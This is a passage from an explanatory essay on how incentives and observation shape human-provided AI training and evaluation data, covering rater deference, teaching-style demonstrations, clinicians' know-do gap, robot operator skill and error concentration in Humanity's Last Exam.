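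If a reviewer has no answer key, the reviewer's mark also rewards raters for predicting someone else's judgment. They have to predict only one particular person, which may be easier. For example, a doctor whose reviewer has twice marked her down for choosing short answers learns to choose longer ones.

### Evidence that raters defer

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, provide the most detailed evidence that data labellers try to work out what somebody else wants. They spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers. When asked what quality meant, people at both companies, and managers at others, said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects. Labellers who were unsure usually asked someone above them instead of discussing the question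 with colleagues. In Buenos Aires, a hard question went from the reviewer to the team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client.

One project gave labellers unusual freedom. As a trial for a larger contract, a potential client wanted them to count vehicles at a petrol station using categories they made up themselves. The team worried that it didn't know what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the company's quality analyst said. The labellers were free to choose the categories, but they still didn't judge independently because they wanted the contract.

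A reviewer called Elisabeth told the researchers that she had been sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she "had been wrong all along". Unlike the doctor who clicks B for the bonus but still believes that A is better, Elisabeth had changed her mind, so a promise of privacy would not bring back her first opinion.

Deferring to the client is often reasonable when the question is how to define a label, such as whether its product should count pick-ups as cars. But the Sofia team also asked the client when they were unsure how to sort photographs of strangers by age, sex and ethnicity. "We usually obey everything that they say," the Sofia company's founder told the researchers. The client can decide that "old" starts at 65, but it may know no better than the labeller whether a woman in a photograph is 64 or 66.

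Miceli and her co-authors chose companies with clear hierarchies and workers from poor or vulnerable groups, partly because they expected power to be easier to see there. Doctors with other sources of income may defer less. The researchers also didn't measure how many labels the deference changed.

People who rate chatbots have more recently described similar pressures. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers about rating Google's AI products. One said that raters who disagreed had to hold "consensus meetings", in which "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist, told Bansal that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation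 may sway the result.

This is one worker's account, and Google said that the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. If so, the bullying would distort Google's measurements of its chatbot, not what the chatbot learns. Bansal also reports that in December 2024 Google stopped letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A rater who can't follow an answer about astrophysics, but may have to defend her rating to a colleague, has little to go on except her guess at what the colleague will choose.

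Asking raters to explain their scores may discourage guessing if they have to use their own words, since a guess is harder to justify than to click. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler describes scoring an assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and writing a justification each time. Her managers urged raters to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guidelines, so raters who gave the same score could submit the same sentence whether or not they had thought about the reply.

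The reviewer may also know less than the person being graded. A former Outlier worker whose field was business told the Communications Workers of America that a reviewer with no business expertise had marked down their work. Managers often told people to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead of offering a proper appeal. This person said the work was subjective, "but they like to say it is objective".

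The union's percentages come from workers it recruited through social media and worker networks, a method that may have attracted people with complaints. The accounts of deference rest on interviews, observation and personal experience, and none measures how often raters changed a label to match others. A collector could measure this by giving the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, grading only one group on agreement, and comparing how often each group picks the less popular answer.

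### When agreement checks work

Agreement checks are cheap and can catch people who aren't reading. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) notes that output agreement can draw out honest answers when most of the crowd holds the correct one. The checks also show where people have understood the instructions differently. The founder of the Sofia company thought this caused more mistakes than laziness did. On a project to mark damage in photographs of cars, for example, two careful people could disagree about where a scratch ended. When labels were inconsistent, her company called the labellers in to agree on a standard.

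Some judgments of chatbot answers have a shared standard too. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind asked raters whether answers broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Two people who apply a rule like this carefully should usually agree.

Suppose a collector asks doctors whether an answer tells the patient to go to hospital, and each careful doctor gets this right 90% of the time. Two careful doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. If half the answers tell the patient to go, a doctor who ticks "yes" every time agrees with a careful colleague only 50% of the time, so grading on agreement gives her good reason to read the answers.

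That reason disappears if 95% of the answers mention the hospital. The careful doctors still match 82% of the time, but the one who always ticks "yes" now matches 86% of the time.

| What the collector asks | How often a careful, honest rater matches a colleague | How often someone who always gives the common answer matches |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better, when 70% prefer the longer one? | 64% | 70% |
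| Does the answer mention the hospital, when half do? | 82% | 50% |
| Does the answer mention the hospital, when 95% do? | 82% | 86% |

A careful doctor who thinks the hospital is missing from one of these answers should expect only about 36% of her colleagues to report the same, because most of the omissions she notices are her own misreadings. Paying her for agreement would lead her to keep quiet about the error the collector most needs to find. So even when the question is factual and most raters are usually right, the collector also has to choose items so that both answers come up often.

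How a collector should treat disagreement on contested questions depends on why it is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three reasons. A collector may want raters to extend its own judgment to more answers than its staff could read, in which case raters should try to match the collector. It may want evidence about what is true or good, and then agreement counts as evidence only if raters reached it independently, without guessing each other's answers or meeting to settle their differences. Or it may think raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave, perhaps because they represent the people who will use it. In that case a rater who disagrees hasn't made a mistake, and removing her discards some of the judgments the collector asked for.

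Much preference data falls outside the first case. As Liu and colleagues point out, people may legitimately prefer different answers, so a comparison often has no true label. How much collectors lose by treating disagreement as error is uncertain. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that surprisingly little research has examined the effects of ignoring disagreement.

Agreement checks do the most damage when a few raters know something the rest don't. Suppose one doctor in ten is a haematologist, and she spots a dangerous drug interaction that the other nine miss. Her choice is the most useful one the collector receives, but it gets the lowest agreement score. Hiring more general doctors would only make her look more reliably wrong. If the collector compared her only with other haematologists, and two-thirds of them noticed the interaction, she could expect 67 cents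 of the $1 bonus for answering honestly and 33 cents for giving the general doctors' answer. But the collector would have to pay at least two haematologists to read every pair.

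## Demonstrations performed for a learner or an examiner

A demonstrator who wants to please a reviewer can adjust much more than a rater can, because she produces every word or movement herself, while a rater only chooses which answer to click. Suppose the collector asks the doctor in the warfarin example to write the ideal reply instead of choosing between two. She could write what she would normally tell a patient, spell out her reasoning so that the model learns it, or add every precaution a reviewer might look for. All of these replies might tell the patient to go to hospital, but a model would learn something different from each.

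### How a learner interprets a demonstration

In imitation learning, a program learns to predict what the demonstrator does next in each situation, and then does the same. In the first step of InstructGPT's training, the model learned this way to predict each next word of the contributors' replies. This kind of training treats everything the demonstrator does as correct, including her detours and mistakes.

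Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is more ambitious. The program works out which goal would best explain the demonstrator's actions, and can then pursue that goal in places she never visited. Researchers write the goal as a reward function, R, which assigns points to outcomes. To get from actions back to R, the program needs an assumption about how people with a given goal behave. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the standard one:

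P(action a | situation s, R) = e^(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ e^(Q(s,a′)/λ)

Q(s,a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every action she could take. Better actions are exponentially more likely, since each extra point of Q multiplies an action's odds by the same factor. λ (lambda) measures how careless she is. If it is close to zero, she almost always takes the best action, and if it is very large, she acts almost at random. With only two actions and λ set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of the reward model's scores.

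The program multiplies these probabilities along the demonstrator's whole path and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / Σ P(path | R′) × P(R′)

Here P(R) is the probability the program assigned to goal R before seeing the demonstration, and the sum runs over all the goals it treats as possible. This learner assumes that the demonstrator does the task as she would if nobody were watching.

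A demonstrator who wants to teach behaves differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues suppose that she imagines what the learner will conclude from each path and favours paths that lead it to the right goal:

P(path | R, teaching) = P(R | path)^α / Σ P(R | path′)^α

The higher α (alpha) is, the more reliably she picks the most informative path. Their illustration is a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples. The sets (2, 2, 2) and (2, 18, 202) are equally likely to come up at random, but a pupil who saw the first would probably think the teacher meant "the number 2".

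The two demonstrators take different paths even on a grid of four squares. The setting comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), where a robot has to learn whether it may walk on grass; the numbers here are illustrative. The demonstrator starts in the bottom left square and has to reach the top right. She can go up first, across grass, or right first, along pavement, and both routes take two moves. λ is 1, and she loses two points for stepping on grass if it is forbidden.

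A demonstrator who is only trying to reach the other corner has no reason to prefer either route when grass is permitted, so she takes each half the time. When grass is forbidden, she is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to take the pavement as the grass, so she takes the pavement 88% of the time. A learner that starts out undecided and sees her cross the grass will be 81% sure that grass is permitted (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12)). If it sees her on the pavement, it will be only 64% sure that grass is forbidden, because she also takes the pavement half the time when grass is permitted.

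A teacher uses these percentages to decide whether to cross the grass. If grass is permitted and α is 4, she crosses it with probability 0.81⁴ / (0.81⁴ + 0.36⁴), or 96%.

| | Demonstrator getting on with the task | Demonstrator teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the grass when it is permitted | 50% | 96% |
| Keeps to the pavement when grass is forbidden | 88% | 99% |

### People do show and do differently

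Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 60 workers on MTurk to move around a grid with three possible goals. All of them knew where the reward was. Half earned a bonus for reaching it, while the other half earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. One goal was up and to the right, and another was in the lower right corner. A player heading for the first goal could make her destination clearer by going up before going right, because moving right first would look like heading for the corner.

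Players had three attempts at each of the two goals where the route mattered. Those who were demonstrating the task took the more informative route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who were just doing it. The difference is notable because reaching the goal already reveals its location. Players who were demonstrating also swerved more on their way to the corner goal, which the model had not predicted. The researchers guessed that a late turn straight towards the goal was meant to signal intent.

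A second experiment, with another 60 workers, came closer to real teaching. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost two points. Demonstrators knew which colours were safe. Some also knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus. These demonstrators walked through several safe colours when they could have kept to plain white tiles. They also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. A standard IRL program recovered the tiles' true values better from the paths meant to teach, even though it treats all paths as ordinary play.

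The bonus and the instructions changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the money. It does show that people with the same knowledge and task will produce different demonstrations when their reasons for doing the task differ.

Looping over safe tiles carried no penalty in this game, and the two groups won about the same number of points. A surgeon or a robot operator who repeated a movement to teach the learner something would waste time and might do damage. The benefit to the learner also depends on its method. The IRL program treated the loops as evidence that the tiles were safe, whereas an imitator would probably learn to loop. Language models trained on written demonstrations are imitators, so if the warfarin doctor explains every step for the model's benefit, the model may well explain every step to patients.

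### Why a helpful demonstrator should not just act optimally

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a rational and helpful person would teach. They describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. A human who cares about the total reward should accept a little less in her own turn if that helps the robot do much better in its turn.

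The example is a small office-supplies workshop. The human values a paperclip at θ (theta) points and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. An expert who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples and earns 1.02 points, compared with 1.00 for making one of each.

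The robot sees two staples and concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The middle of that range is 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 points to her. If she had made one of each, a robot expecting an expert would have concluded that she valued the two equally and made 50 of each, worth 50 points. Her own demonstration would have been worth 0.02 points less, but the robot's output would have been worth 4.1 points more.

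Making one of each earns 1 + 50 = 51 points in total, while making only staples earns 92 × (1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). The self-contained expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrators on a larger grid with several areas of high and low reward. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. A demonstrator programmed to teach visited more than one good area, and the robot did better after watching it than after watching the expert, across 500 randomly drawn reward functions. These demonstrators were programs that knew exactly how the robot would interpret their actions, which few human contributors know. The researchers still advise designers to expect experienced users to choose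 demonstrations that speed up learning, whatever the software assumes about them.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

If some demonstrators teach and others simply do the task, the designer has to decide which to expect. Milli and Dragan call a demonstrator "literal" if she just does the task and "pedagogic" if she teaches. A literal learner assumes that she is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes that she is teaching. Their proof ranks the four combinations by U, the benefit that demonstrator and learner share, with the demonstrator written first:

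U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

All three inequalities follow from the definitions. The first holds because a pedagogic learner is the best possible learner for a pedagogic demonstrator. The second holds because a pedagogic demonstrator does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal demonstrator would. The third holds because a literal learner is the best possible learner for a literal demonstrator. So mistaking a teacher for someone just doing the task never leads to a worse result than the opposite mistake.

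The lawn example shows why. A learner that wrongly takes a teacher for a literal demonstrator sees her cross the grass and correctly infers that grass is permitted, but is only 81% sure when it could have been 99% sure. Suppose instead that the demonstrator is literal, grass is permitted, and she happens to take the pavement, as she does half the time. A learner that expects teaching reasons that a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were permitted, so it wrongly becomes 96% sure that grass is forbidden.

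Milli and Dragan then ran both kinds of learner on the human paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Pairing a pedagogic learner with people who were just playing gave the worst results, as the proof predicts. But even with people who had been asked to teach, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner, though that difference could easily be due to chance. One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a group with that mix, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

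The mix explained only part of the pedagogic learner's poor performance, and giving the learner a more accurate description of human behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. It is therefore safer for anyone collecting demonstrations to assume by default that people are just doing the task, not teaching, although the evidence comes from about 60 people playing one simple game.

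The proof also requires that the demonstrator and the learner benefit from the same outcome. If a contributor loses her contract when a reviewer marks her down, she benefits from satisfying the reviewer, whether or not the model learns the right lesson. The teaching formula still describes her if P(R | path) is redefined as the probability that the reviewer passes her work. She will produce much the same demonstration as a good teacher if the reviewer rewards exactly what a good teacher would show, but she will add precautions if the reviewer counts them. In that case, Milli and Dragan's ranking guarantees nothing about either kind of learner.

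### Clinicians who know it is a test

Health researchers have measured how much clinicians' behaviour changes when they know they are being assessed. The researchers describe a patient to a clinician and ask what she would do. They also send an actor with the same symptoms and a fixed script to her clinic, unannounced, and record what she does. The difference between what she says and what she does is called the know-do gap.

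*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) tested 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar. In one case, a father wants treatment for his two-year-old son, who has diarrhoea. The only medicine the child needs is oral rehydration salts, a cheap and widely available powder that prevents dehydration. All 340 practitioners answered this case as a test, and 178 of them also saw an actor playing the father.

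| Treatment for the child with diarrhoea | Said so in the test | Did so for the unannounced father |
|---|---|---|
| Rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| The correct treatment, with nothing unnecessary | 3.5% | 0% |

The visits lasted 1.6 minutes on average. Most of these practitioners knew about the salts and still didn't offer them. There was almost no gap for pneumonia, where 11.8% left out antibiotics in the test and 14.8% did so with the actor. But they knew little about pneumonia, so there was little knowledge for the test to bring out.

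Studies of tuberculosis found gaps of a similar size. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that the same providers chose a chest X-ray or sputum test more often when they knew they were being tested than when an actor posed as a patient, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. The gap appeared in the Chinese study, *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, even though the researchers had told providers to proceed as they would with a real patient. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* concludes that a lack of knowledge can't explain the poor care in these cases, because the same providers were compared in both settings.

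Research on the gap between tests and unannounced visits suggests that clinicians try to please someone in both settings. *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (Wagner, 2024) reports randomised experiments in India in which some patients said they wanted rehydration salts. Prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. The belief that patients don't want the salts accounted for an estimated 42% of the failure to prescribe them, while shortages accounted for 6% and financial incentives for 5%. The test may have come closer to these providers' medical judgment than the visit did, because they no longer had a patient's wishes to consider.

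### When an observer sits in the room

Many demonstrations fall between a test and a secret visit, because the demonstrator does real work but knows that someone is recording it. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, studied how doctors in the Arusha region of Tanzania changed their behaviour when they knew they were being observed (the Hawthorne effect). They asked patients leaving the consulting room what the doctor had done, which let them measure care before any observer arrived. Quality was steady beforehand and rose by 13 percentage points when the observers came. It then declined, and was close to its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations.

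In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, Leonard and Masatu (2008) found that the average doctor asked about half of the recommended questions and carried out about half of the recommended examinations, but did about 10 percentage points more when the research team first arrived. Unobserved colleagues in the same clinics did not change. The observer was a fellow doctor, so the observed doctors may have made the extra effort to look competent to a peer. This motive also matters where experts perform for one another. The doctors had nothing else to gain, because the researchers had told them that the study would not affect them.

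Observation also changed how many laboratory tests doctors ordered. They ordered more in three of the organisations and fewer in another. The research team had already suspected that this last organisation was selling patients unnecessary tests, and the head of one of its clinics said it had explicitly asked doctors to order more, to look for undetected conditions. Doctors apparently did what they thought was proper when a colleague was watching, whether that meant ordering more tests or fewer.

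The effect of being watched appears to vary between clinics, and some studies have found little or none. The review *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* found three attempts to measure it, including the Tanzanian one. In another, care looked better under observation than with unannounced actors by a median of 16.4 percentage points, but the difference ranged from slightly below zero to 61 points depending on the measure. The third compared clinic records and found no meaningful difference. *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* likewise reports that, according to clinic registers, 66% of observed children and 68% of unobserved ones received correct care. Registers may miss the effect, since a health worker who skips an examination can still write down the right treatment. But *Directly Observed Care*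 also describes early results in which care was similar whether or not providers knew they were being observed.

All of these are medical studies, and none collected demonstrations for an AI model. Four in five of the practitioners in Bihar had no medical degree, so a collector shouldn't expect gaps of that size from specialists paid $300 an hour. The gaps would probably run in the same direction, though, because a doctor who writes an ideal answer for a collector is in much the same position as one answering a test case. She has no queue outside and no patient asking for antibiotics, and she knows someone will grade the result.

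Test answers may be the better training data for a collector who wants a model to give good advice. A model trained on the test answers from Bihar would recommend rehydration salts far more often than one trained on recordings from the same clinics. But the answers mislead a collector who treats them as a record of normal practice. A company that compares its chatbot with doctors' written answers is comparing it with doctors at their most careful, so the chatbot may look worse than it would against the care that patients usually get. Tested doctors also don't have to weigh an extra scan against its cost or the patient's time, so a model that imitates them could learn to recommend every test that might conceivably help. Collectors can avoid the examiner's influence by recording work that people would be doing anyway, but queues and patients' wishes then affect what the doctors do.

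Given the decline in Tanzania, a simple precaution is to record long sessions and compare the first ten cases with later ones. If they differ, the demonstrator was probably performing at the start. This would work less well on the platforms that hire experts for AI laboratories, where reviewers keep grading and can end a contract at any time. The Tanzanian observers sat quietly, gave no feedback and had no power over the doctors, which may be why the doctors stopped reacting to them.

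### Clumsy operators and hurried ones

Robots need demonstrations of movement, which an operator usually provides by steering the robot's arm remotely. The effects of incentives are harder to separate from those of skill here, because a bad demonstration may come from an operator who can't do the task well or from one who didn't make the effort.

The demonstrator's skill has a large effect. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators each demonstrate every task 50 times. They then trained several programs on different mixtures of these demonstrations. One simple imitator used only the current observation, while another also had a memory of recent ones. The table gives their success rates in simulation at picking up a square nut and fitting it on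 a rod.

| Demonstrations used for training | Simple imitator | Imitator with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from the adequate pair | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 200 from the inexperienced and experienced pairs | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding clumsy demonstrations to good ones made the simple imitation program perform worse but improved the one with memory, so a collector needs to know which program will learn from the demonstrations before deciding whether to discard the weak ones. Both programs did best when they learned from a single experienced operator. Some of that advantage may come from consistency, since several people will solve the same task in different ways.

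Mandlekar and colleagues also made a dataset that included deliberate failures. One operator demonstrated how to put a drinks can in a bin from 100 starting positions, once properly and once by tossing the can outside. The imitator with memory succeeded 70.0% of the time after training on all 200 demonstrations, compared with 92.0% after training on 100 from the inexperienced pair. The simple imitator succeeded 64.0% and 56.7% of the time, respectively. An operator who fumbles while trying to put the can in the bin still demonstrates the right goal, which may be why the imitator with memory learned so well from beginners. Few paid operators would deliberately miss the bin, but the comparison suggests that an operator's intent can matter more than her skill.

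Surgical data have the same problem. JIGSAWS, a public dataset from Johns Hopkins University and the company Intuitive Surgical, records surgeons with different amounts of experience as they practise suturing, knot-tying and passing a needle with a surgical robot. Researchers use it to study how novices' movements differ from experts'. But a trainee might make small, hesitant movements because he lacks practice or because he knows that someone will score the recording, and researchers can't tell which by comparing novices with experts.

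Neither dataset separates the effect of incentives from that of skill. Mandlekar and colleagues grouped operators by proficiency and did not compare ways of paying them, so their results can't be used to predict the effect of a speed target. The weaker operators' demonstrations took longer, so a collector could reasonably use short demonstrations as a sign of skill. But if the collector pays more for short demonstrations, some operators will hurry, and a short recording may then come from an expert or from someone who jerked the arm into place. Pay per graph had a similar effect on the workers who searched for planets.

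An experiment could separate the effect of pay from the effect of operator skill. The collector would have the same operators work under both hourly pay and a speed target, in random order, and train one program on the recordings from each scheme. Each operator's skill would be much the same under both, so any difference between the programs would come mainly from the pay.

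## Prizes for questions that AI models get wrong

Data collectors can also pay experts for questions that an AI model gets wrong. In November 2026, for example, Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

A computer can apply such a rule in seconds, but the rule only tests whether the model's answer differs from the question writer's. A question can therefore qualify because it is too hard for the model or because the writer's answer is wrong.

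### Why collectors want hard questions

Easy questions stop being informative as models improve. By 2025, leading models were correctly answering more than 90% of the questions in MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give this as their reason for building a harder test.

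Hard questions are useful in training too. Laboratories often have a model attempt the same question many times, then train it to make the attempts that match the answer key more likely. The model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts match or all of them fail, so the most useful training questions are those it solves occasionally. A prize for questions the model never answers correctly therefore suits a test better than a training set.

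### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-known collection of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, compiled it from questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which later appeared in Nature. With only 550 prizes, many contributors could expect authorship but no money.

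Contributors had to supply a short answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. Software then put the question to several leading models. The question advanced only if the models answered it incorrectly or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed the questions in two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers graded each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from about 6,000 candidates. They published 2,500 and kept others private, to catch models that had memorised the public ones.

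*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) didn't require reviewers to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to see whether a question is clear and its solution plausible. But one published question is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and few reviewers could confirm that number so quickly unless they already knew it.

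### How the filter concentrates errors

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and make honest mistakes in 5% of the answers, so 50 questions have a wrong answer key. Models solve 90% of the other 950, so the filter removes 855 of them and leaves 95. It removes none of the 50 with a wrong key, because a model that works out the correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. Of the 145 questions that remain, 50 have a wrong key, or about 34%.

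In general, if w is the share of submissions with a wrong key and s is the share of sound questions that models solve,

share of survivors with a wrong key = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

This assumes that models never make the same mistake as the writer. When they do, the filter removes the question and the share falls a little. In the table, the writers' error rate stays at 5% and only the models' accuracy changes.

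| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong-key questions left | Share of survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The filter leaves all 50 bad questions in place but removes more sound ones as models improve, so the same writers, working just as carefully, produce a test with a higher share of wrong keys each year. It also leaves fewer questions to check, because a specialist has to examine only 145 to find all 50 errors. To bring the share of wrong keys back down to 5% without losing any sound questions, reviewers would have to find 45 of the 50 errors.

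The invented figures are fairly close to the real ones. Of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, about 19%, or 13,000, stumped the models and went to reviewers. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong answer key and the models' answers failed to match any of those keys, these questions would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. This estimate is rough because the true share of wrong keys is unknown and a question that was edited and resubmitted counted as two attempts.

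### Honest slips and trick questions

Suppose the doctor in the warfarin example enters such a contest. She describes a 78-year-old woman who takes warfarin and has a headache, and asks what the woman should do. The models suggest paracetamol and a call to her doctor. The answer key is "go to an emergency department now", because the woman has hit her head, but the question doesn't mention the injury.

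The doctor may have had a real patient in mind and forgotten to write down the crucial fact. Or she may have included it, watched the models answer correctly, and deleted it. The resulting question is the same, so an auditor can't tell which happened. If she forgot the fact, a colleague who reads the draft would probably help. If she deleted it, she already knows what is missing and will stop only if such questions no longer win prizes.

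Honest writers can also introduce errors by revising a question until the models fail. A writer whose question is too easy will change it and try again, stopping once the models get it wrong. They may fail because the last edit made the question harder, or because it accidentally made the question ambiguous. The exam's rules encouraged some revision. For example, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, contributors could add answer choices to make a lucky guess less likely.

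Repeated attempts also let through questions that are sound but not especially hard. A model that solves a question 90% of the time has a 52% chance of failing at least once in seven independent attempts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges this kind of noise and, partly because of it, treats small differences between scores near zero as weak evidence of progress.

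### What the audits found

The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers' own estimates are lower. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counts against a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from different thresholds for calling an answer bad.

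The two checks also relied on different authorities, one on experts and the other on published research. Both can overstate the number of errors. An expert who disagrees with an answer may be the one who is mistaken. And because the exam accepted questions based on unpublished work, a literature check could count a chemist's correct answer as wrong if her new result contradicts an old paper.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, while several AI models made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts then decided whether each question was sound. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. In the end, 668 questions passed as released, 1,143 were repaired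 and 689 remained uncertain.

One repaired question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model (the "target") by having a "draft" model propose words for it to accept or reject. The writer asked what share of words the target would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips can introduce tiny differences between the two calculations. In theory the share is exactly 1, and Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1. The writer may have confused theory with practice or wanted to catch models that knew only the theory.

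More questions were good than the 668, or 27%, that the team passed at first, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain questions are ones the team couldn't settle, often because it lacked the expertise. Among the physics, engineering and humanities questions that it didn't pass at first, the team was unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. It could usually decide about the mathematics questions that it didn't pass at first, and it found 37% of their answers wrong.

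The models' scores before and after the repairs allow a better estimate of how many repairs mattered. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on all text questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

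That 26% includes corrections to notation, so the share of these questions with wrong answers is lower, but some of the uncertain questions probably have wrong answers too. The estimate is therefore roughly consistent with both FutureHouse's and the organisers' figures. Judging from all three audits, probably between 15% and 30% of the public questions had a serious fault.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence that the repairs were right, because AI models helped to find the faults and suggest corrections. Some new answers may be closer to what models tend to give, whether or not those answers are correct. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to experts, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an expert who is unsure may defer to several models that agree.

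### Where the exam stands now

Models' scores have risen sharply since the organisers first tested them, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 25.3% for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 reached 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses for its own tests. This means the answer key is wrong on at most 44.5% of those questions, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the question writers or has memorised the published answers.

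Artificial Analysis now treats the original exam as a legacy test. Its main index uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions that counts for 10% of a model's overall score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. FutureHouse has also released a smaller set of checked biology and chemistry questions. A shorter exam is more reliable only if people chose its questions by checking the answers. A collector who kept only the questions that newer models still failed would apply the same filter a second time and further raise the share of questions with errors.

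### Whether the prizes are to blame

These error rates don't show that prizes made anyone write worse questions. In the invented example, honest mistakes in 5% of submissions were enough to spoil 34% of the test, and the result would be the same if the writers were unpaid. Writers are also more likely to make mistakes in very hard questions, which are harder to check, whatever the writer's motive.

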